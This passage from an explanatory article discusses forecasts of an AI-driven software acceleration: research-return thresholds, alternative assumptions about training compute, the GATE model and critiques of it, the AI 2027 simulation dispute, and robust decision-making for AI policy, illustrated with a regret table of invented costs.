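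This calculation assumes that every point contributed equally. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing, so 9% may understate the current effect. A different figure for software progress would also change the answer. They cite one estimate of tenfold a year for all of AI development, which would raise the returns to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%.

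Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, total efficiency would only double. AI might also speed up the easily checked parts of its own development without improving as much at other work. Research would then accelerate long before AI had much effect on most of the economy.

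The most important assumption concerns training compute. Researchers usually model capability C as algorithmic quality A multiplied by training compute T. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative in which large training runs are needed to benefit from good algorithms:

C = A × T or C = min(A, T) × T

The two equations give the same result as long as A is no larger than T. If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles under both. If A then rises to 10,000 while compute stays fixed, capability grows another 100-fold under the first equation and not at all under the second. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that gains from better algorithms depend partly on the scale of compute. But labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to keep building larger ones. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for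 algorithms that work well in small runs, so these experiments don't rule out fast progress.

### A range from one model

Each of these models can produce a range of results, but only those its structure allows. In GATE, a single planner decides how much the whole economy invests in chips, other equipment and research, and rapid expansion costs extra. The model leaves out data as an input to AI, new tasks that might appear as old ones are automated, and productivity growth from anything other than AI.

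Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who questioned low estimates of σ, reviewed GATE and found that its 95th-percentile scenario was slower than Greenblatt's own median. Greenblatt therefore sees an even chance of progress at least as fast as that median, while the probability in GATE is below 5%. Giving the two views equal weight would put the chance at a little over 25%, five times the probability from GATE alone. Running GATE more times would not produce this higher figure.

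GATE has an optional setting in which the simulated investors don't know how much compute automation will take, so they invest more cautiously and learn over time. This makes the simulated economy more realistic, but it doesn't test the equations that describe that economy.

### Do detailed simulations give guesses false authority?

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. A critic of its growth curve suspected it spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Readers who see code, appendices and probability curves may assume that they rest on data, although many of the inputs are guesses. This presentation can also hide how little a model's complexity adds. A one-line calculation without any feedback nearly reproduced the most quoted result of Forethought's simulation of a software explosion.

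The AI Futures Project accepts that only some of its inputs have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses. It replies that everyone who forecasts AI relies on such guesses, and that a model at least makes them explicit so others can change them. Davidson has conceded part of the objection, agreeing that Forethought's range for software's limits is too narrow.

In the AI 2027 dispute, the simulation made a questionable curve look more credible than it was, but the critic could find the problem only because the forecasters had published their code. An expert who simply announced the same date would have been harder to correct. The best protection is probably to publish a model with the simplest calculation that gives a similar answer, since readers can judge a line of arithmetic much more easily than a simulation.

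### Choosing a policy without one probability

If experts can't agree on the equations, they may never agree on the probability of a jump. Policy analysts call this *deep uncertainty*. One response is *robust decision-making*, a method developed at RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts test each policy across many models and inputs, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and try to improve it. They do this instead of estimating a probability and choosing the best policy for it.

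As an example with invented costs, suppose a government can leave AI development alone, limit it strictly now, or monitor it and prepare a limit it could impose quickly.

| Policy | Cost if progress fades | Cost if there is a jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Strict limit now | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Monitor and prepare | 5 | 40 | 20 |

*Regret* is the difference between a policy's loss and the lowest loss any policy could have achieved in the same future. If a jump happens without a limit in place, the loss is 100 instead of 20, so the regret is 80. Monitoring is never the best choice in hindsight, but it has the smallest worst-case regret.

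Monitoring also has the lowest expected loss if the probability of a jump is between about 8% and 56%. Two forecasters who put that probability at 15% and 50% could therefore choose the same policy without settling their dispute. Only someone confident that the probability is outside that range would have reason to prefer another policy.

The next step is to look for what would make the chosen policy fail. Monitoring works only if the government notices the acceleration and acts in time. If a jump came so fast that the loss under monitoring was 90 instead of 40, monitoring would no longer be the best choice at any probability. Whether a jump can be that fast depends on the structures that forecasters disagree about, especially how short the rounds of improvement can become. Ord suggests requiring the leading labs to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement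 learning. A government could use those reports to judge whether it still had time to respond.

Analysts using robust decision-making must still judge which futures to include and how bad each would be. An extreme but barely plausible scenario can dominate a comparison based on worst-case regret. If analysts leave out a structure such as a linked hardware loop, a policy can also look robust when it isn't.
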